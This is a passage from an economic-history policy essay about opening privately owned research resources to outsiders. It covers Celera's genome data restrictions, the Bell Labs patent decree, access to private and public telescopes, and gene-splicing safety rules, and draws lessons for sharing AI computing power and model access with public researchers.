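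The two sides discussed merging their work in late 1999, but the talks collapsed, largely because Celera wanted to control commercial use of the combined sequence for several years. They published separately in February 2001. The journal *Science* usually required authors to deposit DNA sequences in a public database, but it let Celera keep the data on its own website. Academics could download up to a million letters a week, about a three-thousandth of the genome, without signing an agreement. To download more, they had to sign an agreement not to sell the data or pass it on. Commercial users had to sign an agreement however much they downloaded.

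Many biologists protested, mainly because a researcher who combined Celera's sequence with other data could not publish the combined database for others to build on. The public project sent its own paper to *Nature* instead of *Science*. The editors of *Science* replied that Celera might otherwise have kept its sequence secret, which was a fair point, since no law obliged the company to publish anything. *Science* made a similar exception in 2002 for the Swiss company Syngenta's rice genome. The following year, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that authors should make the data behind a paper freely available when they publish, and that companies should get no exemption.

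Drug companies were paying Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year, according to press reports that Williams cites, while universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. Subscribers knew that the public project would soon give away the same genes, but Venter said "they didn't want to wait for it."

Celera was selling a two-year head start, and a business like that doesn't last long. Venter left in January 2002 as the company turned towards developing drugs. In 2005, when the data had lost most of its commercial value, Celera put its sequence in the public database.

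### Drug companies that paid for openness

Other companies had begun paying to make gene data public before the Bermuda meeting. In 1993 the drug company SmithKline Beecham bought privileged access to a large private collection of gene fragments held by Human Genome Sciences, a firm that worked with Venter's previous institute. Merck, a competitor, faced having to negotiate for data it needed for its own research. In 1994 it paid Waterston's laboratory at Washington University in St Louis to produce a rival collection, the Merck Gene Index, and release it to everyone, without asking for early access itself.

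The SNP Consortium repeated the approach on a larger scale in 1999. A SNP, or single-nucleotide polymorphism, is a place where people's DNA commonly differs by a single letter. Researchers use SNPs to trace inherited disease. Ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust put up about $45 million to find 300,000 SNPs and publish them. One of the ten was SmithKline Beecham, which had paid for exclusive access six years earlier. The consortium filed patent applications to establish that it had found the SNPs first, then let the applications lapse, so that nobody else could patent them. By 2001 the consortium and the public project had published a map of 1.4 million SNPs.

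These companies shared data without a government ordering them to, which is evidence for the owner-control view. But they made their money from drugs and wanted gene data, which they used to develop them, to be cheap. Merck lost little by giving away its index and made its competitor's collection less valuable. Celera could not have done the same in 2001 without giving away most of what it sold. An owner's willingness to share therefore seems to depend on what the owner sells, and a change of business can reverse it.

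### The cost of Celera's restrictions

Celera's 2001 draft contained 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced, about 6% of the genes known when the economist Williams did her study. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and anyone could use each gene freely once it had been publicly sequenced. This gave Williams a natural experiment, because some genes had spent a year or two under Celera's terms and others had spent none.

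The simplest comparison is between Celera's genes and those the public project released in 2001. By 2009 the average Celera gene had appeared in 1.2 scientific papers, compared with 2.1 for the public project's genes. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the public project's.

Those gaps probably exaggerate the harm. The public project had first targeted genes with known medical importance, such as the one for Huntington's disease, so the genes left to Celera looked less promising for research. Williams dealt with this partly by adjusting for each gene's location and the number of papers about it before 2001. After these adjustments, and measured against the average gene, Celera genes still had 12% fewer papers, a 22% smaller chance of use in a test, and a 28% smaller chance of a reported link to a trait or disease. Her headline figure of 20 to 30%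 is a fair summary of these results, although the figure for papers falls below that range.

She also followed the same genes over time. Researchers published about 0.11 fewer papers a year on a gene while only Celera had read it, a large difference given the average of 0.24 for all genes. The number of papers rose in the first year after the gene became free and stayed at the higher level. If researchers had been holding back finished work until the restrictions ended, the number should have risen briefly and then fallen.

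Her most convincing comparison uses only Celera's genes. Among these, the number of earlier papers about a gene did not predict whether the public project would reach it in 2002 or 2003. Yet for years afterwards, researchers had reported links to traits for fewer of the genes freed in 2003. The two groups eventually had similar numbers of new papers each year, but the later group never caught up in total. The results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research for each extra year under Celera's terms.

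The restrictions had a surprisingly large effect, given that academics could use the data for non-commercial research and publish what they found. Williams suggests that academics were unsure what they had agreed to. One scientist told Williams she didn't know whether the ban on redistribution stopped her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. The problem for companies was that they usually negotiated a licence only after discovering something useful. By then they had already spent the research money, and Celera could ask for more.

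The study can't show how much research the world lost in total, because some scientists probably worked on a free gene instead of a Celera gene. If the free gene was just as promising, little was lost.

### Bell Labs under the 1956 decree

Bell Labs was part of the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly, which also included the manufacturer Western Electric and the local telephone companies that bought its equipment. In 1949 the United States government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split the manufacturer into three companies. The government alleged, among other things, that Bell kept competitors out by refusing to license its patents.

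Bell was already sharing the transistor before the case ended. From 1952 any company could license the patents for a standard $25,000, and Bell ran training sessions for the buyers. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, find that patents building on the transistor jumped afterwards, and that young and small companies were responsible for a disproportionate share. Sony, then a struggling young firm, took a licence in 1953 and had a successful pocket radio by 1957.

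It is hard to say whether this counts as unforced sharing. Bell's managers were reluctant to draw attention to their market power while a lawsuit was pending, and commentators saw the licences as an attempt to placate the government. But some of Bell's engineers wanted outsiders to improve the transistor because Bell would benefit too. Both motives favoured sharing, so we can't tell from this episode what Bell would have done without the lawsuit.

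The settlement of January 1956, a consent decree, went much further. Bell had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge. These were 1.3% of the patents then in force in the United States. Bell could charge reasonable royalties on later patents but could not refuse to license them. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect by counting how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's old ones. An inventor who builds on a patent has to cite it even if the licence is free. The study matched each of 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with patents owned by others that had the same publication year, technical field and number of earlier citations. The two groups received citations at nearly the same rate until 1954. Bell's patents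 received more from 1955, by which time people involved could have known what the settlement would contain.

Without the decree, the matched patents suggest that a Bell patent would have received about 0.115 citations a year from other companies between 1955 and 1960. The decree added 0.020, so the increase was:

0.020 ÷ 0.115 ≈ 17%

That comes to roughly 940 extra citations if the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. Four large companies, among them General Electric and RCA, already had arrangements to use Bell's patents, so they gained nothing from the decree. Their citations of Bell's patents did not rise, so it is unlikely that Bell's technology had simply become more fashionable.

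Citations are a rough measure, since patent examiners add some of them and a citation is weak evidence that the new invention was any good. The main finding nevertheless held up in the published version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), which reports a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications but none within it.

That last result fell short of the government's aim, which was to open the telecommunications market. Competitors could now copy Bell's telephone equipment for free but had almost nobody to sell it to, because Bell's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other firms' telephones. The decree instead helped makers of measuring instruments and audio equipment. Telecommunications patenting increased after the government broke up the Bell System in the 1980s.

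AT&T had proposed the licensing itself, in 1954, to keep the company whole. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied for the company. The Secretary of Defense called separating Western Electric "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". Investors seem to have liked the prospect of a settlement, since Watzinger and colleagues find that AT&T's shares outperformed those of comparable companies by around 11% in early 1954. The government had obtained licensing that was valuable to thousands of outsiders, on terms AT&T was happy to accept.

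### Why gene patents seem to have mattered less

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or commercial investment. This is surprising if Celera's terms held back research and freeing Bell's patents encouraged it. They linked the gene sequences claimed in American patent applications to later work on those genes, and two tests gave the same result. One compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. The other used the fact that some patent examiners are stricter than others, so luck partly decides which applications succeed.

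| Study | What the owner controlled | Comparison | Effect on later work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Williams | Celera's gene data, by contract, for up to two years | Genes free for anyone to use | 20–30% less |
| Sampat and Williams | Patents on genes | Genes in unsuccessful applications | None of importance, on average |
| Watzinger and colleagues | A dominant company's patents | Similar patents that stayed restricted | 17% more citations once free |

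All three results can be true because the owners controlled different things. A patent application discloses the invention, so a scientist can read the sequence whether or not the patent office approves the claim. Academics also tend to ignore patents, and patent owners rarely sue them. Celera's contract restricted the data itself, and anyone who wanted to see it had to accept the terms first. Surveys that Williams cites suggest that difficulty in getting data and materials changes what biomedical researchers work on.

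Bell's patents differed from gene patents in another way. A company can't sell an electronic device without licences for the technology inside it, and Bell preferred to trade licences with firms that had patents of their own. Start-ups had few patents to trade, which fits the finding that small firms gained far more from the decree than large ones did.

The transistor case suggests that the price of a licence mattered less than the certainty of getting one. Nagler and colleagues find a large increase in inventions building on the transistor patents in 1952, when Bell offered everyone the same published terms and help using the technology, but no further increase when royalties later fell. By contrast, Celera's commercial customers had to negotiate individually, often after they had made a discovery.

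The two gene studies may differ because Celera's genes were worse in some way that Williams failed to measure. Sampat and Williams found that patented genes already looked more valuable before anyone patented them, so a simple comparison can easily mislead. The comparison within Celera's own genes makes an unmeasured difference a less likely explanation, though the groups are small and some of the yearly differences are only weakly significant. An average effect of roughly zero also does not rule out serious harm from particular patents. Myriad Genetics, for example, used its patents on two breast cancer genes to stop other laboratories from offering tests, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that naturally occurring DNA was not patentable.

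### Whether the race was worth it

Celera's defenders can accept everything Williams found and still say that the company did more good than harm, because it made the public project hurry. The timing supports them. The project had insisted on a nearly perfect sequence, but five months after Celera's launch it added a rough draft to its plans and moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003. It soon set an earlier date for the draft as well. Williams notes that many observers credited Celera with the change. The project started most of its large-scale sequencing in mid-1999 and finished in April 2003.

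There is no similar project without a rival to compare with the human genome race, however, so how much of the two years to credit to Celera is a guess. Sulston and Waterston had proposed a faster, rougher sequence in the mid-1990s, before Celera existed, and better machines would have sped up the work anyway. Celera probably did bring the draft forward, since funders who had been slow to accept that proposal found the money and the will once they had a competitor.

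The defence is stronger than it first appears, because Williams compared Celera with a world in which it read the same genes and gave the data away, not one in which it never existed. Without Celera, researchers would have waited for the public project to reach those 1,682 genes, until 2002 or 2003 if it had kept to the same schedule and perhaps later if it hadn't. The restrictions wasted part of the benefit of reading the genes early, but they probably left few researchers worse off than if the company had never started. The main exception is anyone who avoided a gene for fear of Celera's pending patent applications.

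Williams concludes that a government or charity could have paid Celera a lump sum to release its gene data, keeping the speed and removing the restrictions. Economists call the equivalent for patents a buyout. Agreeing on a price is difficult, particularly if companies begin collecting data in the hope of a buyout.

### What made the owners share

The evidence favours the bargaining view. Funders required daily data release as a condition of funding, and competition from the public project limited Celera's exclusive hold on its genes to about two years, even though no law banned selling sequence. If the public project had given up in 1998, as some people suggested, subscribers would have had much less reason to expect free data.

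In the Bell Labs case, supporters of public law would emphasise that AT&T offered its patents because the government was threatening to break it up. No purchase or polite request had achieved as much. But the case also shows the limits of a settlement that the owner helps to design, because AT&T gave up patents it could do without and kept the customers that protected its monopoly.

These cases are a stronger test of companies than of committed patrons. Venter did not own Celera, and its investors expected a return. After he left, he put much of his own money into a nonprofit institute, which in 2004 published the DNA it had collected from the Sargasso Sea and in 2007 published his own genome. The owner-control view predicts this openness from a scientist freed from shareholders, although by then he also had no database to sell.

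A better test would be a founder who has secure control and valuable data and faces neither a public rival nor a lawsuit. Some AI labs fit that description better than Celera or Bell did. Letters or minutes showing that AT&T had decided to license the transistor before the government sued would also support the owner-control view. A funder could test whether companies need exclusive rights before they will enter a race like the one for the human genome by offering a large prize for data released immediately and seeing who competes.

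## Sharing instruments: private telescopes and public access

The three views disagree about how outsiders get to use an instrument that a private owner has paid for. Supporters of owner control expect a committed patron to open it to whoever has the best ideas. Supporters of bargaining say governments can pay for time on it and should also build their own instruments. Supporters of public law doubt that either arrangement will last unless a law requires it.

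Sharing a telescope is harder for its owner than sharing DNA data. Celera could have given its sequence away and still had it, but a telescope usually points at one patch of sky at a time, so the staff can't use it on nights given to outsiders.

### Palomar and Kitt Peak

In 1950 the best telescopes in the world stood on two mountains in southern California. Andrew Carnegie's money had paid for the observatory on Mount Wilson, and Rockefeller money for the 200-inch (5-metre) telescope on Palomar Mountain, which opened in 1948. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the Carnegie Institution ran the two together. *The Contentious Role of a National Observatory* (McCray 2003) describes access as depending largely on being on the staff, with some nights for a small number of lucky visitors. The owners also decided which visitors were suitable. Palomar did not officially give a woman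 observing time until 1965, when Vera Rubin observed there.

By contrast, any astronomer could apply for time at Kitt Peak National Observatory, near Tucson, Arizona, whoever employed them. Other astronomers reviewed the proposals and picked the best. The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for the observatory, and a consortium of universities called AURA managed it. Construction began in 1958. The disadvantage was that Kitt Peak's telescopes were small or middling for its first decade, and its 4-metre telescope was still unfinished in 1970.

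Private money also helped fund public astronomy. In the mid-1960s the Carnegie Institution hoped that the Ford Foundation would pay for a Southern Hemisphere copy of the Palomar telescope. The foundation instead gave $5 million for a 4-metre telescope that AURA would run in Chile, and the NSF matched it. Many astronomers at Caltech and Carnegie blamed AURA for taking their money, but McCray thinks the blame was unfair.

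### Greenstein against Goldberg

Jesse Greenstein and Leo Goldberg both grew up in Brooklyn and became friends at Harvard in the 1930s. Greenstein later ran astronomy at Caltech, where he had plenty of time on the Palomar telescope. Goldberg ran departments at Michigan and Harvard, which had no large telescopes, and helped found Kitt Peak National Observatory.

Greenstein wanted to give the next big telescope to whichever observatory had done the most with the last one. In a 1963 letter he called this "the benevolent dictatorship of the elite". He also thought the national observatories took money from the research grants of people like his colleagues. A national observatory needs running costs every year it stays open, and by the end of the 1960s the NSF was spending over $10 million a year on its national optical observatories, far more than it gave to astronomy at universities.

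Goldberg accepted that a great observatory such as Palomar had to keep improving. But he thought astronomers without a rich employer deserved a chance to use good instruments, and merit alone should decide who got to use them. He also wanted the national observatory to be first-rate, though many of its users did not especially want that. Astronomers from small colleges mostly needed a few reliable nights a year on a modest telescope and a place to train students.

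Greenstein's case depends on whether a few people with a lot of time discover more than many people with a little. Palomar's astronomers had a superb record, but they had the best telescope as well as the most nights, so we can't tell from their record how much the extra time helped. The history of telescopes has no comparison as clean as the one Williams found among Celera's genes.

The dispute ended badly for Goldberg. He became director of Kitt Peak in 1971, and in 1974 AURA's board chose Greenstein as its chair, which made him Goldberg's superior. That summer Goldberg encouraged his staff to plan a 25-metre telescope with 25 times the light-collecting area of Palomar's. Greenstein told Kitt Peak's head of engineering that nobody would build it. The board refused to let Goldberg stay past 65 and began looking for his successor two years before it had to. One of Greenstein's Caltech colleagues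 called AURA's draft mission statement for its observatories "evil", and in the final version AURA promised that the national observatories would not dominate the large private ones.

A public rival can therefore become less ambitious, even if it keeps its budget, when people who depend on the private instruments help govern it. AURA chose Greenstein even though he was open about his views.

### How the Keck gift hurt the national telescope

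After Goldberg left in 1977, Kitt Peak and two university partners cut the plan from 25 metres to 15. The smaller telescope would have cost more than $100 million, and it died in six steps:

1. By 1982 the partners, the University of California and the University of Arizona, had ambitions for large telescopes of their own. The National Academy of Sciences had ranked the national telescope highly, but astronomers were slow to rally round it. Goldberg predicted in a confidential letter that Congress would never pay for it once the private telescopes had their money.
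2. On 3 January 1985, Caltech announced that the W. M. Keck Foundation, built on an oil fortune, proposed to give it $70 million for a 10-metre telescope in Hawaii. The donor and Caltech had negotiated in late 1984, which is why some histories give that year.
3. The following month, Physics Today's *Keck Foundation offers Caltech $70 million for 10-m telescope* (1985) described a widespread feeling that the country might not get two giant telescopes before 2000. Officials at the NSF worried that politicians would ask why the government should build one when astronomers could use somebody else's.
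4. The New York Times quoted Greenstein as saying that Keck would far outperform the Hubble Space Telescope, and for much less money.
5. Edward Boland, who chaired the congressional committee that approved the NSF's budget, was furious. At a hearing in February 1985 he pointed out that the government had already spent $1.175 billion on Hubble, which had not even launched. Nobody from the NSF dared to bring up the 15-metre telescope.
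6. AURA abandoned the project within two years. In 1990 Congress approved the first money for Gemini, a pair of 8-metre telescopes in which the United States had only a half share.

Boland's comparison was poor. In a Physics Today editorial from the same month, *All hail the Keck ten-meter telescope project*, Greenstein explained that the two telescopes complemented each other, because Hubble would see finer detail from above the atmosphere and Keck would gather more light. He added that federal support for science had to remain much larger than private support, but a politician looking for savings had no incentive to consider that caveat.

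The gift was only one cause. Federal astronomy budgets had stopped growing, and the national telescope had little support even before the Keck gift. The University of California also had its own plan for a 10-metre telescope, based on a $36 million bequest from another donor that ran into difficulties in late 1984. The Keck gift probably ended the national project's remaining chances. Private generosity therefore still did harm, mostly to astronomers who would not be using Keck.

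The Keck telescope was also only partly privately funded. Keck's $70 million covered most of an estimated $85 million construction cost, and the University of California, a state institution, agreed to pay the running costs for a period. The two universities controlled the observing time, so California's taxpayers were paying for the state's astronomers to use the telescope.

According to McCray, private institutions controlled more than 75% of the light-collecting area available to American astronomers by 2001. The National Research Council's *Optimizing the U.S. Ground-Based Optical and Infrared Astronomy System* (2015) gives 80% for 1995. For 2015, it reports that 76% of the time on telescopes of 2 metres or more was closed to the general community. Area and time are different measures, so these figures can't show a trend, but the private share was about three-quarters throughout. Roughly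 half of American astronomers had no access to a private telescope and relied mainly on public ones.

### Buying nights

The government no longer had the best telescopes, so it tried paying for time on private ones. In 2002 the NSF began the Telescope System Instrumentation Program, which offered private observatories money to build instruments, such as cameras and spectrographs, to analyse the light their telescopes collected. In return, an observatory had to provide public observing time worth half the money it received.

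Keck won the first two awards. One gave $2.75 million for a spectrograph called OSIRIS, and the other $1.14 million for a year's design work on a second instrument. According to Keck Observatory's *Keck Opens for Competitive Access* (2002), a night on one of its two telescopes was worth $47,400. The sum runs:

- total award: $2.75 million + $1.14 million = $3.89 million
- time owed: half of $3.89 million = $1.945 million
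- nights owed: $1,945,000 ÷ $47,400 ≈ 41

*Keck Doors Opened* (Feder, 2002) reported that astronomers would have about two years to compete for the publicly available nights on the Keck telescopes. The two telescopes have about 1,460 nights between them in that time, so the public got roughly 2.8% of the nights.

Whether that was cheap depends on what the instruments were worth to people outside Keck. If the government only wanted time, it paid about $95,000 a night, twice the stated value. If it would have paid for half of the instruments anyway, it paid the stated value. The visitors did not necessarily get to use what their taxes had bought, either. NOAO's *Telescope System Instrumentation Program* (2011), the rules for a later round, notes that the public nights usually came with an observatory's existing instruments. (NOAO was the national optical observatory, which ran the scheme for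 the NSF.)

Observatories calculated the value of a night from their running costs plus a share of what the telescope and its instruments had cost to build. That price is also odd for Keck, because it partly charged the public for construction that a donor had mostly paid for. The 2011 rules let owners use any method, though NOAO published each winner's calculation.

The scheme's best feature was that it selected visitors independently of the telescope's owner. NOAO's committees reviewed the proposals as they did for Kitt Peak, so an astronomer with a good idea and no connections at Caltech could get time on Keck. Later rounds also let observatories sell nights directly. They were paid in instalments that depended on a yearly check that visitors had been satisfied, so an owner who treated visitors badly would have lost the next payment.

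The National Research Council found that the programme distributed $33 million and opened 453 nights on large telescopes over its life. It also helped pay for 13 instruments. The total was about 45 nights a year across all participating observatories, far from equal access. But most American astronomers could not have had these nights before, and the programme cost less than half as much as the Keck gift.

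### What became of the exchange

The government ended the programme. The astronomers who proposed it had wanted $5 million a year, but it received an average of $3.2 million. Applicants learned from the 2011 rules that the NSF had requested no money for it for the following year. By 2015 the National Research Council was calling the programme "now-canceled" and asking for something like it to return. More than ten directors of private observatories had told the Council's committee that they would open their telescopes if the incentives were good enough. The committee estimated that $1 million to $2 million a year would buy 20 to 40 nights on 8-metre-class telescopes.

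The NSF made the idea part of a broader competition, the *Mid-Scale Innovations Program in Astronomical Sciences (MSIP)*, in which public access was one of four categories, alongside new facilities and other large projects. The National Research Council thought that the program had too little money and that nothing in its design directed money towards access. Some public nights survived, and NOIRLab, NOAO's successor, was still offering time on Keck in the second half of 2024. NSF's *MPS Astronomical Sciences Research Programs (MPS Astro)* (2026), published in August, again invites observatories to trade telescope time for instruments, but they must compete with every other kind of large project for one to three awards.

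Las Cumbres Observatory (LCO), a private network of robotic telescopes around the world, shows how precarious public access to private telescopes can be. An NSF grant paid for open access to the network from 2017 to 2024. The Heising-Simons Foundation, a family charity in California, then took over the cost, according to LCO's *Open Access*. The observatory has since suspended its standard calls for proposals from late 2026 into 2028 and directed the foundation's money to a few large projects and to time that the director allocates. Anyone may still apply for that time, but the director now has more say over who gets it, which is closer to Palomar's system than to Kitt Peak's.

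The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, a public rival to the private telescopes, has done well by doing something they don't, which is to photograph the whole visible sky every few days. The NSF and the Department of Energy paid for most of it, after early gifts from the software billionaires Charles Simonyi and Bill Gates. Nobody else has an instrument like it, so other countries have offered time on their telescopes in return for rights to its data. The *NSF NOIRLab Call for Proposals* for early 2026 lists Japan's 8.2-metre Subaru telescope among the facilities open to American astronomers under this arrangement. A state that owns something unique can barter for access to other facilities, which depends less on the annual budget than buying access does.

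### The Schmidt observatories

In January 2026 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt announced the largest private programme in astronomy for decades. Their organisation, Schmidt Sciences, will pay for a space telescope, Lazuli, with a 3-metre mirror (Hubble's is 2.4 metres), and will fund or part-fund three arrays of small telescopes and radio dishes on the ground. Schmidt Sciences puts Lazuli's cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and Universe Today's *Can Philanthropy Fast-Track a Flagship Telescope?* gives a figure of $500 million. *27 Exoplanet Targets for the World's First Private Space Telescope* (Gough, 2026) reports that the launch date has moved from 2028 to 2029.

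The access policy for the Schmidt telescopes is the opposite of Palomar's. *Eric and Wendy Schmidt to fund space telescope, three ground-based observatories* (Astronomy, 2026) reports that no university, team or nationality will have reserved time, and that the people building the instruments will have to apply like everyone else. Schmidt Sciences also promises to release the data to everyone quickly. It made these commitments without pressure from a funder or a rival. If the Schmidts keep the promise, it will be the best evidence in astronomy for the owner-control view.

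The Schmidts' reputation is mostly what holds them to their promise of public access. Roy, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Lazuli Space Observatory*, describe the access terms as guidelines, and Schmidt Sciences' *Four novel observatories expanding access* lists open data as a pillar of the programme without giving conditions. A meeting in Florence in November 2026 was meant to explain how observing time would work. Pete Klupar, who leads the engineering, praised the speed that comes from having the Schmidts as sole shareholder, and the same arrangement would let them change the policy quickly. Universities lead the three ground projects, and their astronomers have made promises too. The team behind one of these projects, the Argus Array, says all of its data will be public. A reversal would embarrass these astronomers, but they could hardly prevent one while the Schmidts paid for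 the projects.

The government may have a little leverage, because the team building one of the arrays would like to put it on Kitt Peak, where the NSF runs the national observatory. The NSF could ask for guaranteed public observing time in return for the site, much as Carnegie required towns to promise running costs in return for a library.

Public access to a private telescope can end when its funder stops running it. Schmidt Sciences plans to run the ground observatories for only three to five years. Melodie Kao, a radio astronomer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, admired the commitment to open data but pointed out that some discoveries, such as planets with long orbits, take many years of observation.

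Some astronomers fear a repeat of 1985. Scientific American's *The First-Ever Private Space Telescope Could Launch before Decade's End* reports that they wondered whether so much private money would encourage further cuts to public funding. The Trump administration had proposed deep cuts to astronomy the year before, and Congress had rejected most of them. Schmidt Sciences insists that it isn't replacing anyone. It originally planned to pay for the riskiest early work and let public agencies take over, and it decided to build whole observatories partly because they didn't. Legislators could use either gift as an excuse for cuts, even though Schmidt Sciences stepped in after public money faltered and the Keck gift came while a public project was still looking for money.

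### Public computing for AI

The scarce instrument in AI is the computer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues for the research group Epoch AI, lists about 500 AI supercomputers. Companies owned about 40% of the computing power on the list in 2019 and about 80% in early 2025. The list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's total, and companies have more reason than universities to keep quiet about their machines, so the true private share was probably higher. It has probably risen since, given contracts like Anthropic's for $630 billion of computing capacity.

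That share is close to the private share of American telescope time, but the public side is in a much worse position in AI. A good telescope stays useful for decades. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, a sixteenfold increase in three years. If a government bought the world's best AI supercomputer, the machine would be ordinary in less time than a telescope project takes to finish its design review.

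Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025 as the most powerful public computer in Britain, has 5,448 AI chips. By Epoch's count, Musk's xAI already had about 200,000 in one data centre in Memphis. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource is meant to give academics computing power, data and models. A federal task force recommended in 2023 that the government spend $2.6 billion on it over six years. The NSF's 2024 pilot was far smaller, with contributions worth $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft. Even the full plan would have cost about $430 million a year, or 2.9% of what Anthropic pays SpaceX under a single contract.

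These schemes can still do what Kitt Peak did for small colleges. A graduate student doesn't need 200,000 chips to study how a modest model works, but studying the most capable models requires a lab's cooperation.

### Nights for money in AI

An exchange like the telescope programme could secure some of that cooperation. This is how its terms might carry over:

| Term | Telescope programme | A version for AI |
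| --- | --- | --- |
| What the owner gets | Money for instruments | Land, power connections or a public contract |
| What the public gets | Nights worth half the money | Chip time, or supervised study of a model's inner workings |
| Who sets the price | The owner, by a published calculation | The market for chip time; negotiation for anything deeper |
| Who picks the users | The national observatory's reviewers | A public panel, with security checks |

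The comparison with Keck is weak on money. Keck valued $3.89 million, but that sum would be negligible to a lab that raises tens of billions of dollars. A 2.8% share of the capacity in the SpaceX contract would be worth about $420 million a year. If the lab gave back half the value of what it received, as Keck did, the government would have to pay $840 million a year for that share. That is more than eight times the $100 million the NSF expects to award in its 2026 astronomy competition.

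Land and electricity look more promising, because AI companies are short of both. The United States government has begun trading in this way. In 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private AI data centres. That October it announced a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD for two supercomputers. Reuters reported that the department would host them, the companies would supply the machines and the capital, and the two sides would share the computing power. The arrangement resembles the telescope exchange, except that the government provides a site instead of a grant.

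Chip time is easy to ask for, but perhaps not the most useful thing a lab could share. Anyone can already rent chips or pay to put questions to a lab's released models. Outsiders usually can't buy access to the internal workings of the strongest models or to versions the lab has not released. Researchers would want that access most, but a lab would be least willing to grant it. An astronomer who spends a night at Keck takes home some data about a galaxy, while a visitor to a lab could leak valuable secrets or help a thief copy the model. The lab would therefore have to let researchers work under supervision on its own systems, and a public panel would have to choose them to keep the lab from favoring its friends.

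The contract would also have to specify which model visitors could use. Keck's visitors could do good work with the older instruments, but a safety researcher studying last year's model might miss the abilities that matter.

### What the telescopes favour

The evidence on access supports the bargaining view. Keck's owners opened some of their nights when the government offered something they wanted, at a price a small programme could afford, and a public body chose who observed on those nights. The government broke the arrangement by cutting the budget. Supporters of public law could fairly reply that a statute is harder to cancel than a grants programme. But astronomers never persuaded Congress to pass one, so the telescopes provide no evidence of whether a statute would have worked.

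The evidence on public rivals is more discouraging. The 15-metre telescope lost to a private one that did much the same job, while the Rubin Observatory thrived by doing work no patron had offered to do. A public AI lab that tried to match the private ones would probably lose to them too. It would have a better chance if it specialised, for instance in testing models or building tools for science that companies find unprofitable.

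The Schmidt observatories will be the fairest test of owner control. If Lazuli's operators turn down some of its own builders in favour of outsiders in the early rounds, and keep that policy through the first serious shortage of money or time, critics will have to concede that a patron can run an open facility voluntarily. A government could learn a lot from one trial with an AI lab. It could offer the lab a site or a power connection in return for a fixed number of research places, let an independent panel fill them, and see whether the lab still honours the deal after a visitor publishes something unflattering.

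## Safety rules where no government money is involved

Some private research could injure people who never agreed to the risk, whereas a patron who refuses an astronomer telescope time endangers nobody. The three views differ on who will prevent such injuries. Supporters of owner control expect a committed owner to set high standards without a law, while supporters of public law trust a safety rule only if it covers privately funded research. On the bargaining view, an owner who needs no grants or permits can ignore the government's rules.

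Governments often put safety rules in the terms of research grants, which is quicker than passing a law but leaves out anyone who doesn't take the money. Such rules have not covered some privately funded work on gene splicing, deep-sea submersibles and solar geoengineering.

### Gene splicing after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's. Some worried that a modified bacterium might escape and give people cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments until they understood the risks. About 140 people met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger. Nobody had the power to enforce the pause, but Berg later said that academic and industrial laboratories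 all observed it, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024).

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory bench, to P4, a sealed building for the deadliest germs. A university that broke them could lose its grants, but this penalty did not affect companies without grants.

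Genentech, the first company built on gene splicing, had opened that April. It and the drug companies entering the field mostly followed the guidelines anyway, for practical reasons. Their scientists came from universities and often still worked in university laboratories, where the guidelines did apply. Any company that wanted to sell a drug would eventually need approval from the Food and Drug Administration. A company that had ignored the national standard would have struggled to defend itself in court after an accident. Following the guidelines voluntarily was also the industry's best argument against a law.

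In line with the bargaining view, the NIH added an incentive in 1978, when it let universities license gene-splicing patents to companies on condition that they followed the guidelines. Stanford managed the patent on the basic technique and had licensed it to 73 companies by the end of 1981.

Complying was sometimes easy, too. Genentech made its insulin gene from chemicals, which the guidelines treated much more leniently than using the human gene, and announced its success in September 1978. That same month, a Harvard team that wanted to work with the human gene had to fly to Porton Down, a British government laboratory, to find a P4 facility it could use, and its experiment failed.

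Congress considered more than a dozen bills to apply safety rules to everyone. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to license and inspect the research, whoever paid for it. University scientists and the American Society for Microbiology lobbied hard against the bills, and legislators disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local ones. Meanwhile, new experiments suggested that the weakened laboratory bacteria were unlikely to survive in people, and Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill in September 1977. None of the bills became law, though Congress never decided that companies deserved an exemption.

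Cambridge, Massachusetts, acted faster. In the summer of 1976, after Harvard proposed building a P3 laboratory there, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings and the city council asked for a pause. The city appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse and a former mayor who sold heating oil. After hearing evidence for about four months, the board recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines, with a few additions and a city committee to oversee it. The council made this an ordinance in February 1977. It applied to everyone in the city, so a company with no grants had to follow the same rules as Harvard.

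When Biogen, a company co-founded by the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert, wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge in 1981, the city extended the ordinance's rules to commercial production instead of refusing. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT probably deserve most of the credit, but a great deal of private research clearly took place under rules that covered private money. Britain applied a similar rule nationally in 1978, when regulations under its workplace safety law required anyone planning such experiments to notify the authorities.

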